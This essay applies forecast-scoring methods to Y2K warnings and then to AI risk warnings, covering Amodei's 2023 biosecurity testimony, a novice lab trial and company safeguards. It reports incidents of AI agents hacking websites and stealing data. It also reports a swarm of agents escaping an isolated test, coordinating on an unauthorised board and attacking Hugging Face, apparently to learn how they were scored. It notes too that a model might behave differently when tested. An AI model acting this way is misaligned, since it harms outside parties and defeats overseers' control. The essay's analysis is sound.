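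Sometimes no forecast can be correct, because the forecast itself affects the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. Many cases always occur without distancing and never occur with it. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true chance 0, and any other forecast leaves it at 100%, so no forecast matches the true chance.

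A forecaster can solve this problem by making two conditional forecasts, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. The officials' choice does not make either forecast false. The method assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it names, and that nothing else affects both the action and the outcome.

Neither assumption fits Y2K very well. Warnings could have done harm by another route, if frightened people had hoarded goods or sold their shares. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem credited Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, with preventing this behaviour. And the organisations with the most dangerous systems had the most reason to repair them.

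The second problem makes it risky to compare a forecast of what happens "if they act" with one of what happens "if they don't". *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. Similarly, someone in 1998 could have expected more date failures at firms that spent heavily, because banks spent more than corner shops. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Bennett's remark about that weekend was close to this form, so it is better posed than most of the warnings, even though nobody could check it.

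### Only the chosen option gets a score

Even with a well-posed pair of forecasts, we only see the result of the option people choose, which gives forecasters a reason to mislead. In another example from Boeken and colleagues, a decision-maker has two options, with a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and picks the one with the better forecast. An honest forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.25, because a 50% event is the hardest kind to predict. If the forecaster falsely gives the first option a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The decision-maker now has a lower chance of success, and nobody can check the false 20% because the first option was never tried.

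Anyone who exaggerates the danger of doing nothing is in the same position. If people act on the exaggerated number, it is never compared with a result.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what will follow from each option, and the organisers cancel the bets on options not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show how these markets can go wrong. A manager is choosing between two developers, and the market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. One trader thinks the true chances are 70% for A and 80% for B. This trader can profit only by correcting A's price, and only if the manager hires A, so the trader has an incentive to make B look worse.

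Chen and colleagues prove that traders have a reliable reason to be honest only if the manager might choose any of the options. The manager has to choose partly at random, then divide each score by the chance of picking that option. If there was a 1% chance of leaving a system unrepaired, scores for forecasts about the unrepaired system would be multiplied by 100. The organisers' possible losses therefore grow without limit as that chance approaches zero.

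Hanson suggests a less demanding version in *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, in which an organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise make. He mainly worries that decision-makers know things the traders don't, so prices reflect the circumstances in which each option gets chosen as well as its effects. One reader doubted that this would work unless the bets were conditional on the random rejection.

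Leaving the power grid unrepaired as an experiment would have been too dangerous, but an agency with thousands of minor systems could have left a random 5% unrepaired and counted the failures. It would have learned more about the danger to those systems this way than from surveys, but nobody seems to have tried it.

According to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), earlier work on decision markets also assumed that the experts had no direct interest in the decision. Marcoccia sold repairs and Rubright wanted protection from lawsuits, so many of the Senate committee's witnesses would not have met this condition.

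### Asking forecasters to predict each other

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which does not require knowing the outcome. The organisers divide good forecasters into two teams that cannot talk to each other, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. If both teams are competent, a person's best guess at that median should be their best estimate of the truth.

To test reciprocal scoring, the researchers asked 1,284 people to predict ten quantities that would be known within weeks, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They scored one group against the real outcomes and a second, the reciprocal scoring group, against the forecasts of 17 people with excellent records. They told a third group that there would be no scoring. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On another measure, which used the whole range of each person's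 forecasts, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes. The paper had not gone through peer review.

The method assumes that at least one participant is known to work hard and that people who work hard will reach similar answers. It also relies on the organisers to prevent cheating between teams. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for long-range dangers that are hard to score by ordinary methods.

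I doubt reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict another team's estimate, would have helped much with Y2K. In early 1999, two diligent teams would probably both have found the usual estimate for faulty embedded chips, predicted that the other team would use it, and earned excellent scores for a number that was probably far too high. Reciprocal scoring can show that well-informed people agree, but they can all be relying on the same bad figure.

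### Tests that still work

An alarming forecast usually depends on some number that people can measure whether or not the disaster happens. For embedded chips, it was the share with a date fault. If the measured figure is far below the one the warner used, that counts against the warner even if the repairs worked, because repairs don't change how many chips originally had the fault. People should agree beforehand whether they are counting chips or systems.

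Testing an unrepaired system by setting its clock forward can produce evidence for either side. The Swedish reactor shutdown supports the warners. If engineers tested a fair sample of complete systems and found nothing worse than wrong dates on screens, that would count against them. The sample matters because people remember the reactor and forget the hundreds of uneventful results. Kraft's test is better evidence than most of the famous ones because we know how many controllers the company checked.

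If people who did little to prepare fared as well as people who did a lot, that counts against the warner, unless the protection spilled over to them. A warner who claims spillover should have to say how it reached the less-prepared group, for example through a patch that owners installed or a published test that showed which machines they could ignore. Otherwise, a warner could use spillover to explain away any result.

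One way to score a warning is to look at early or partial versions of the harm. If unrepaired programs that handled future dates had run through 1999 without trouble, that would be strong evidence against the warner. The failure of British card terminals in late December 1999 is evidence for the warner. A partial repeat is due in 2038, when the clocks in some Unix systems reach their limit. The committee did not expect widespread problems then, partly because the 2038 limit affects particular systems, while the two-digit year was a common programming habit. It also thought Y2K had made people more alert to such dates, so if little goes wrong in 2038, that will be hard to interpret too.

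If the danger is real and the protection works, harm should fall as protection rises. If harm is the same at every level of protection, that counts against the warning. Countries are hard to compare this way because heavily computerised ones had both more to lose and more to spend. Similar organisations are easier to compare. According to the committee's final report, shops that had not updated a card program called ICVerify could not settle the day's payments after closing, although their customers noticed nothing. This supports the claim that the fault was real, and also the sceptics' claim that many of the failures were bearable.

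The first two tests are the most useful, because they measure the danger before anyone has done anything about it.

### Six predictions

The table applies these tests to claims made by the committee, its chairman or its witnesses, or widely accepted at the time.

| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3% of embedded chips have the fault (usual estimate, early 1999) | Wrong | Tests in late 1999 put the share at about 0.001% |
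| The biggest impact may be abroad, where things may be "even more tumultuous" (committee, February 1999) | Wrong | The committee later acknowledged fewer problems than predicted |
| The federal government will not finish all its most important systems in time (committee, February 1999) | Borne out | Agencies reported 99.9% ready in December 1999, just short of all |
| Utilities will fail and cause major disruptions (Marcoccia, June 1998) | Wrong | Utilities had only minor or local faults |
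| The grid will certainly fail if the rollover comes this weekend (Bennett, June 1998) | Untestable | The rollover came after 18 more months of repairs |
| Very small firms may get by on paper until their computers are fixed (committee, February 1999) | Borne out | Few reported lasting trouble, though nobody counted the failures |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The federal prediction is true only if "all" is read strictly. Anyone who read it in the Special Committee's February 1999 report would have expected a bigger shortfall than 0.1%, and if the committee had given a percentage, that figure would probably have been wrong.

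The forecast about other countries could also get a better mark if it meant only that they would fare worse than the United States. The power loss at the Ukrainian nuclear plant and the 8,900 Russians without heating would then give it some support. I have marked the forecast wrong because the committee was clearly warning of serious disruption, and it already knew that these countries were behind. The committee said it had underestimated how much work was done in the last two months of 1999, which explains the mistake but does not make the forecast correct.

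Marcoccia's forecast is easy to score because he attached no conditions to it. Bennett's claim about the weekend is harder to score because it was conditional. Siebenthal's early tests mostly found nuisances, which suggests that "certainly" was too strong, but the Midwestern generator that shut down twice suggests that Bennett had some reason to worry. We can't tell from either result what the whole grid would have done.

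The reassuring forecasts did better. In February 1999 the committee expected the telephone network to come through without significant problems, and it did. It also thought a prolonged national blackout unlikely, and there wasn't one. But that month it described local and regional outages as "a distinct possibility", a claim that no result could have contradicted.

### Judging the forecast and judging the decision

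A wrong forecast can lead to a sensible decision. Suppose that repairing a system costs $1 million and a failure would cost $10 million. Repair is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 10% ($1 million ÷ $10 million). If 100 firms each face a 20% chance, repairing every system costs $100 million, while waiting costs about $200 million because about 20 systems would fail. Repair is the right decision for all 100 firms, even though about 80 of the systems would never have failed.

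In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) also treat a forecaster's skill at telling real dangers from harmless ones as separate from the decision about when to sound the alarm. That decision depends on how much people mind missed dangers and false alarms. The paper illustrates the distinction with curves loosely based on forecasting tournaments.

| Share of real dangers that set off the alarm | False alarms, best forecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
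|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The last two columns give the share of harmless cases that also set off the alarm. The best forecasters would raise the alarm in nine out of ten harmless cases if told to miss almost nothing. Somebody looking only at the false alarms would think these forecasters useless. The Senate committee was closer to the bottom row than the top, which may have been reasonable for the power grid and much less so for office computers.

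Tetlock and colleagues were replying to the writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had called research on forecasting tournaments a "masquerade" because it offers little insight into rare catastrophes. Tetlock and colleagues accepted that their tournaments used questions with answers between 10% and 90% likely, and that nobody knows how far the skill extends to very unlikely events. But they argued that taking precautions against the worst case still depends on someone's unstated probability estimate, since no government can prepare for every frightening scenario.

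### A break-even for $100 billion

One way to make the unstated probability explicit is to ask how likely the disaster had to be for the money to be well spent. The Commerce Department estimated that the repairs cost $100 billion, about 1% of American output in 1999 (roughly $9.6 trillion). If the failures would have cost 5% of a year's output, or $480 billion, the repairs had to reduce the probability of that loss by at least 100 ÷ 480, or about 21 percentage points, to pay for themselves.

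The repairs would have roughly paid for themselves if they cut the chance of disaster from 30% to 9%. If the chance started below 21%, even perfect repairs could not have paid for themselves by this measure. The next table shows the same calculation for other costs and losses.

| Cost of repairs | Loss of 2% of output | Loss of 5% | Loss of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 26 points | 10 points | 5 points |
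| $100 billion | 52 points | 21 points | 10 points |
| $134 billion | 70 points | 28 points | 14 points |
| $225 billion | Cannot pay | 47 points | 23 points |

The $50 billion row applies if half of the $100 billion went to computers that firms needed anyway. The bottom two rows use International Data Corporation's estimate and the top of Gartner's range.

The repairs also prevented harm short of disaster. If leaving the fault alone would certainly have caused billing errors and lost work costing 0.5% of output, about $48 billion, then only the remaining $52 billion of the $100 billion has to be justified by the risk of disaster, and the threshold falls from 21 points to 11. Counting injuries and deaths, or the benefit other countries got from American test results, would lower the threshold further, while counting faults that the repairs introduced would raise it.

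The calculation covers the whole effort, so it can't show whether the last $20 billion was worth spending. Someone who thinks there was a one in three chance of losing 5% of output, and that the repairs removed most of that risk, should approve of the total spending. At a one in twenty chance, they should not, unless smaller losses would have added up to a large amount.

### The calculation the committee did not publish

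In its final report the committee judged that the effort was justified and the spending necessary, because the risks of inaction were "too dire to justify a lesser effort". It relied on the testimony and research it had in 1998 and early 1999. That is the right evidence for judging the decision, since nobody in 1998 could have known the results of January 2000. But the committee gave no probability, no estimate of the loss, and no comparison with a smaller programme, so a sceptic can fairly object that it never calculated whether the money was well spent.

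The committee had some excuses. It had no power over private spending, which was most of the total, and its leaders had said in February 1999 that the data needed to predict the outcome did not exist. But a break-even calculation needs only a cost and a few possible losses, and readers can then judge whether the probability needed to justify the spending is believable.

Bennett's rough forecasts were that the grid was certain to fail without more work and had a 40% chance of failing with it, which implies a reduction of 60 percentage points. If a grid failure would have cost 5% of a year's output, or $480 billion, that reduction was worth 0.6 × $480 billion, or $288 billion, nearly three times the whole national bill. But he never said how long or how widespread a "failure" would be, and a blackout of a few hours would have cost far less.

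If the committee had published a range of losses and thresholds in its February 1999 report and said which it believed, readers could have checked its reasoning against the chip tests at the end of the year. A chip failure rate thousands of times lower than expected should have changed estimates of the danger. In its final report, the committee lists the lower rate among the reasons for the smooth rollover, and in the next paragraph says the spending was necessary.

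## Judging warnings about AI when safeguards may be working

People who warned about Y2K knew they would get some kind of answer on 1 January 2000, but warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) have no such date, and the companies that build AI are adding safeguards while people still argue about the risks. Some people in that argument cite Y2K as evidence that predicted technological disasters don't happen, and others cite it as evidence that a disaster may not happen because people worked to prevent it.

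### Y2K as a reason to relax

People often compared AI warnings to Y2K in the autumn of 2026. That September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI company Anthropic and posted that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. About a week later Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, suggested that somebody had planned the panic, though he admitted there was no direct proof. Smith (2026) made the same comparison in November in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. Titles like these persuade only readers who already think Y2K was a false alarm.

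George Pitcher (2026), who worked on the Y2K date fault at the British Cabinet Office, makes a fuller argument in *AI alarmism is all too human*. He counts Y2K among many apocalyptic warnings about technology, but he also writes that no aircraft crashed "because we were on top of it". That is the repairers' explanation, and it is a reason to prepare for AI just as thoroughly. Pitcher partly accepts this, because he expects regulated markets to keep AI as safe as nuclear power stations. He disagrees with the people he calls alarmists mostly about how hard that will be, and Y2K can't settle that question.

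His other example is SATAN, a 1990s program that searched networks for security holes. He is right that it did not cause the predicted chaos, but he says this was because it was a controlled tool, when its programmers had put it on the internet in 1995 for anybody to download.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, rests its case on a list of failed scares, including the population bomb, peak oil and a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. The essay contrasts that prediction with 7 million deaths from Covid-19. That is roughly the number governments reported, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Either figure makes the pandemic warning a poor example of a false alarm. Such lists also leave out warnings that came true, and they mix dangers that never existed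 with dangers that people reduced.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026) does not mention Y2K in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, but he identifies a problem with scoring forecasts. If someone says AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade, and we are all still here in 2036, that person can claim to have been 90% right. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, and we give each an even chance of being right. If humanity is wiped out, nobody will be left to score them. If it survives the decade, the chance that the first was right is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or 47%, so we will have learned almost nothing about which forecaster was right, even if nobody added any safeguards.

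Mueller contrasts this caution with Hans Morgenthau's 1979 forecast that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. That unconditional forecast has failed so far. But Mueller also agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. Anyone who believes this needs some kind of warning to know which innovations to restrain.

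### Y2K as a reason to prepare

In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, Peggy Noonan wrote in late 2023 that we have to focus "as if this is Y2K, only real". She passed on an acquaintance's theory that because 2000 turned out all right, few people worried about what computers did next, such as feeding destructive messages to children. If that were true, the preparedness paradox would have done serious harm by leading people to apply the wrong lesson to a different danger. But she offers no evidence that people reasoned this way, and in a CBS poll after the rollover, most Americans credited the repairs for the smooth transition.

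In a personal blog post, *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, Bryan (2026) fears that AI safety is heading for the same preparedness paradox. The polls also fit poorly with his view, at least for the first few weeks after the rollover.

The closest comparison is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026 that could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Anthropic gave access only to a limited number of firms, according to Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). *What Mythos changes about your risk*, published by the cyber insurance company Resilience, reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had survived for 27 years. Twelve launch partners, including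 Microsoft, Google and Apple, joined an effort to patch important systems before similar models spread. Anthropic put up $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations.

In *Y2K 2.0*, the technology writer Anil Dash (2026) compares this to the 1990s, when every organisation had to update its systems at once. This time, he writes, we don't know which systems need fixing or when the deadline is. The comparison works fairly well because a flaw in a program exists whether or not anybody attacks it. Once the flaw is patched, outsiders can confirm from the old code that it was there, so they can judge the danger separately from the protection. Anthropic published few details at first, which angered many observers and meant that outsiders could do little of this checking in April. The $104 million is about a thousandth of what the Commerce Department estimated Americans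 spent on Y2K, though it leaves out the partners' own staff time.

Dash is less careful about the past. He writes that experts "in truth" protected everyone from the worst effects of Y2K, but a quiet New Year alone can't show that.

Zachary Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, thinks people on both sides remember the wrong part of Y2K. A federal standard of 1968 and a national one of 1971 both allowed two-digit years. By the 1990s, people who had never touched a computer depended on those choices through their electricity, telephones and banks. Loeb sees AI entering banking, telecommunications and the oil and gas industry in the same way, but he says Y2K cannot tell us whether AI will end the world. This modest version of the comparison is probably the soundest. It also suggests that somebody could now start an inventory of the essential services that rely on AI, much like those of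 the 1990s but without the hurry.

### The biological weapons warning of July 2023

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one of the few warnings about AI that include a timeframe when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, said that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require expert knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei warned of "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Many more people might then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale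 attack.

This was a conditional forecast about what AI would be able to do between July 2025 and July 2026. Amodei did not predict an attack. He also did not put a number on "substantial", so he could have meant 5% or 50%. He was looser elsewhere in the same document, where he promised to discuss "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security over the next two to three years without attaching a condition.

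Other people's accounts soon left out the condition. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, quoted the forecast without it in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, perhaps because Amodei left it out when he spoke. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that he feared AI could be used to create dangerous viruses "in as little as two years". A Washington Post report, reposted in Red Sky Alliance's *AI to Create BioWeapons?*, said he predicted that malicious people would get around the industry's controls, which is nearly the reverse of what he wrote. Scoring his forecast from the press version would be unfair to him, just as it would be unfair to Bennett to score his remark about the power grid without its condition.

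Amodei extrapolated from three trends. He said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that training methods became twice as efficient every year. Together, these multiply to about 6 to 20 times a year, or roughly 30 to 400 times in two years. These figures measure what goes into a model, but his forecast depended on how much each increase would help a person at a laboratory bench, which nobody had measured. He described his own findings only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. That was sensible given the subject, but it meant that outsiders could not check the findings.

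### What the laboratory trial found

The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. "LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The five tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

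Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

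The trial was too small to refute Amodei. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study had expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

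Bayes' rule shows how much the result should change our minds. Suppose we initially thought AI was equally likely to have tripled the odds or made no difference. A trial would fail to find a significant difference 27% of the time in the first case and about 95% in the second. The chance that AI tripled the odds therefore falls from 50% to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.95), or 22%. The same calculation for a doubling lowers the chance from 50% to 40%. So the trial is fairly good evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one.

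The researchers used models without their safety classifiers, the programs that watch conversations and block dangerous ones. Like the tests in which engineers set a computer's clock forward, the trial shows what a system does before its protection takes effect. Classifiers therefore can't explain why the AI group did so poorly, though the models may still have had some training to refuse dangerous requests. But the trial's result, unlike a clock test's, also depended on how people used the system. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work, and more skilled users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

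The trial's date also matters, because it ran two years after the hearing, at the very start of the period Amodei had named, and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

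### The safeguards the companies added

Meanwhile, the companies were adding the guardrails that the forecast depended on. By the time of the hearing, Anthropic had already trained its models to be less willing to answer harmful biology questions. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

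These were reasonable decisions, but a safeguard that a company adds because it can't rule out a danger is weak evidence that the danger exists. Y2K spending was weak evidence of danger for the same reason.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with those models in June 2026, gives Amodei more support. The company wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The card appeared a month before the end of the three years in his warning. However, he had warned that AI would greatly widen the range of people who could mount an attack, and the card's finding concerns groups that are already well resourced. The company was also assessing its own product, as most firms did in the Y2K surveys.

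| Part of the 2023 warning | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI will become much better at biology | By 2025 leading models were beating experts on several written tests | Borne out |
| Without guardrails, AI may be able to supply all the missing steps | Novices with AI did no better at the whole sequence in mid-2025; Anthropic reported significant help for well-resourced groups in June 2026 | Not borne out for novices by 2025, open for 2026 |
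| Many more people could then carry out a large attack | No public test | Open |

The first verdict is the easiest to defend and the least important. On the second verdict, a fair critic could say the forecast was early, but "substantial risk" is too vague to disprove.

### Open-weight models as a comparison group

Amodei had worried that bad actors might repurpose open-source models if powerful enough ones became available. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it, and try to undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI do not cover these models, so the people who use them are the nearest equivalent to the countries that did little about Y2K.

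The comparison has two weaknesses. Some safeguards protect everybody, whichever model a customer used, as when a firm checks orders for synthetic DNA. The larger problem is that attackers are rare. Every unrepaired computer reached the rollover on the same night, but an AI model leads to biological harm only if somebody wants to use it that way.

If one group makes a serious attempt every ten years on average, and AI gives it a one in four chance of success, we should expect a successful attack about once in 40 years. The chance of three years without one is then about 93%. If we had thought this danger and no danger at all equally likely, three years without an attack would lower the chance of danger only from 50% to 48%. The absence of any publicly known large-scale biological attack with AI's help is therefore weak evidence of safety. Repeating Hong's trial with a strong open-weight model,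 after researchers had removed its training to refuse, would be far more informative.

### Break-ins by AI agents

*Is This the Singularity?*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future, cites Axios's reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in which their models did things outside evaluators would consider problematic. In some of them, models hacked an Australian government website and stole data from private companies.

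In the best-known case, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a supposedly isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them.

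The preparedness paradox doesn't cover these cases, because the companies had taken precautions and the intrusions happened anyway. The intrusions are direct evidence that agents sometimes break into systems while pursuing a task, and that isolation can fail without anyone noticing at the time. They also count against claims that the existing safeguards were enough, but they don't show that AI would try to kill people.

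"Tens of thousands" is a poor measure of the problem, for the same reason that "2 to 3% of chips" was. The incidents may range from trivial rule-breaking to data theft, and the total means little unless we know how many times the companies ran their models. If the companies published incidents per thousand runs, graded by severity, outsiders could see whether the rate fell as safeguards improved.

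The incidents also did not follow the order Amodei expected. In 2023 he put the risk of biological misuse two to three years away and listed the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems among the long-term risks, which he called abstract and distant. By the summer of 2026 there was public evidence of AI agents escaping control, though in a far milder form than he feared, and none of a biological attack. He may have misjudged the order, or safeguards may have held back biological misuse while the precautions around agents were weaker. The laboratory trial favours the first explanation, at least up to mid-2025, because the models gave novices limited help even without classifiers.

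### Warnings since September 2026

Several newer warnings include some sort of deadline. Amodei said in September 2026 that an AI swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). This too is a forecast about capability, so it could be correct even if no AI swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027.

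24 Kanal's *Техногіганти вже готуються до катастрофи через ШІ*, a Ukrainian news article from October, reports that some specialists expect a catastrophic incident within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that disables banks, the internet, electricity or water. Anyone could check this forecast in October 2027 if the specialists say beforehand how large an attack would count. OpenAI is already rehearsing for such an event, so if nothing happens, people will argue, as they did after Y2K, about whether the preparations prevented a disaster or the warnings were exaggerated.

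In November Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity's actions over the next year would matter greatly, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The article also quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. When that year passes, nobody will be able to tell whether it really was the last chance. The article also reports a more testable claim from an Anthropic mathematician, who believes that he and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody had verified the proof, but other mathematicians can check it line by line. None of this newer material tests the 2023 warning about biology.

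Details also change as these warnings spread. The Irish Times reported that the Anthropic whistleblower put the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 at more than 10%. According to Prospect, Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all by the end of the decade, while his former colleague Evan Hubinger gave the figure of more than 10%, for the next ten years. The newspaper seems to have combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability.

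The Ukrainian report also has an older example of a dated warning. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a calculation in *Science* predicting that overpopulation would bring doomsday on 13 November 2026. They had extended the world's past population growth until the curve reached infinity. Growth slowed because of education, cities and new ideas about family life, which had little to do with the warning, and there are now about 8 billion people. We can see why the forecast failed without arguing about the counterfactual, because demographers measured the growth rate as it fell.

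### Where the comparison with Y2K fails

Bryan lists several differences between Y2K and AI. One is that Y2K had a deadline, whereas the danger from AI is "perpetually five years away". He overstates this a little, since Amodei did give dates. But there will be no point at which everyone agrees that the danger has passed, and a year without disaster won't show that it has.

Informed people also disagree about what the fault in AI is, including whether the worst problem exists at all. By 1998 the reason a two-digit year could cause trouble was well known, and the dispute was about how many systems had the problem and how much it mattered. The most useful test of a Y2K warning was to take a sample of equipment and count the faults, which can't be done for AI without agreement on what the fault is.

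Programmers also knew how to fix the Y2K bug, and a payroll program that passed its test in 1998 was still sound in 1999. Anthropic and OpenAI replace their models several times a year, so a reassuring test result can be out of date within months. People also connect the models to new tools after testing, which changes what the models can do. A sufficiently capable AI system might even behave differently because somebody is testing it, which a clock can't do.

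Y2K failures ranged from small to large, and many happened years early, so engineers could learn from the small ones. It is unclear whether the worst AI outcomes also have smaller versions to learn from. The attack on Hugging Face could be an early sign of a system escaping human control altogether, or an ordinary security failure with an unusual attacker.

One response is to test the argument in parts. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides the case for extinction into three steps and examines each: AI improves itself faster and faster (an "intelligence explosion"), it becomes far cleverer than people, and its goals lead it to kill them. Researchers can measure the first step fairly directly by recording how much of the work of improving AI the systems do themselves. El Louadi's summary of the people he criticises is less reliable. He says two 2025 publications claim that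 such an AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, but one of them is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes the prediction conditional on someone building the AI.

### Who gains from the warning

Amodei's company, Anthropic, had taken about $300 million from Google by the time of the hearing, according to the reposted Washington Post report. He asked Congress for tougher controls on chips, compulsory safety tests for new models and money for research on testing. Compulsory tests would have been easier for Anthropic than for rivals that had done less safety work. But he also told the senators that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. Most companies do not ask for that, though a slowdown hurts a leading company less than those trying to catch up.

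Critics think the industry profits from fear more generally. Paris Marx makes the accusation in the title of *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Pitcher believes scare stories attract investment. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings might be partly a marketing strategy, and urged the public to be wary of companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk".

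She has identified a real difference from Y2K. Marcoccia got rich by repairing a fault that other people had made, whereas an AI company makes the product, warns about it and sells the protected version. But a profitable warning can still be true, and neither Marx nor Pitcher shows that the warnings bring in more money than they drive away.

One way to check a warning is to see whether people without the same interest agree. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and professor at the University of Montreal, testified at the same hearing. He said in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that many leading researchers had shortened their estimates of how long AI would take to reach human levels of ability. That supports Amodei's general concern about speed, but not Anthropic's unpublished findings about biology, for which the company was still the only source.

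Véliz is also sceptical of the forecasters who have no product to sell. She points out that nine experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity at 30.5%, while a group of 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction at 0.38%. She concludes that we are "clueless". The first figure is about 80 times the second, but the nine were forecasting to 2200 and the 89 only to 2100, and extinction is a narrower outcome than the death of most people. Much of the gap may remain after allowing for these differences, but nobody can say how far apart the forecasters are until they answer the same question.

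### What a witness could state in advance

Robert Bemer, a computer scientist, wrote in 1979 that dropping the first two digits of the year meant a program "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". The remark, which Loeb quotes, is a good model for a warning because it identifies the fault, the date and how things would go wrong. Bemer gave no probability and did not guess at the consequences, so he could have got little wrong.

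A witness in Amodei's position could have gone further and told the subcommittee:

- what to measure, such as the share of novices who complete a harmless imitation of the dangerous work, with the safeguards switched off
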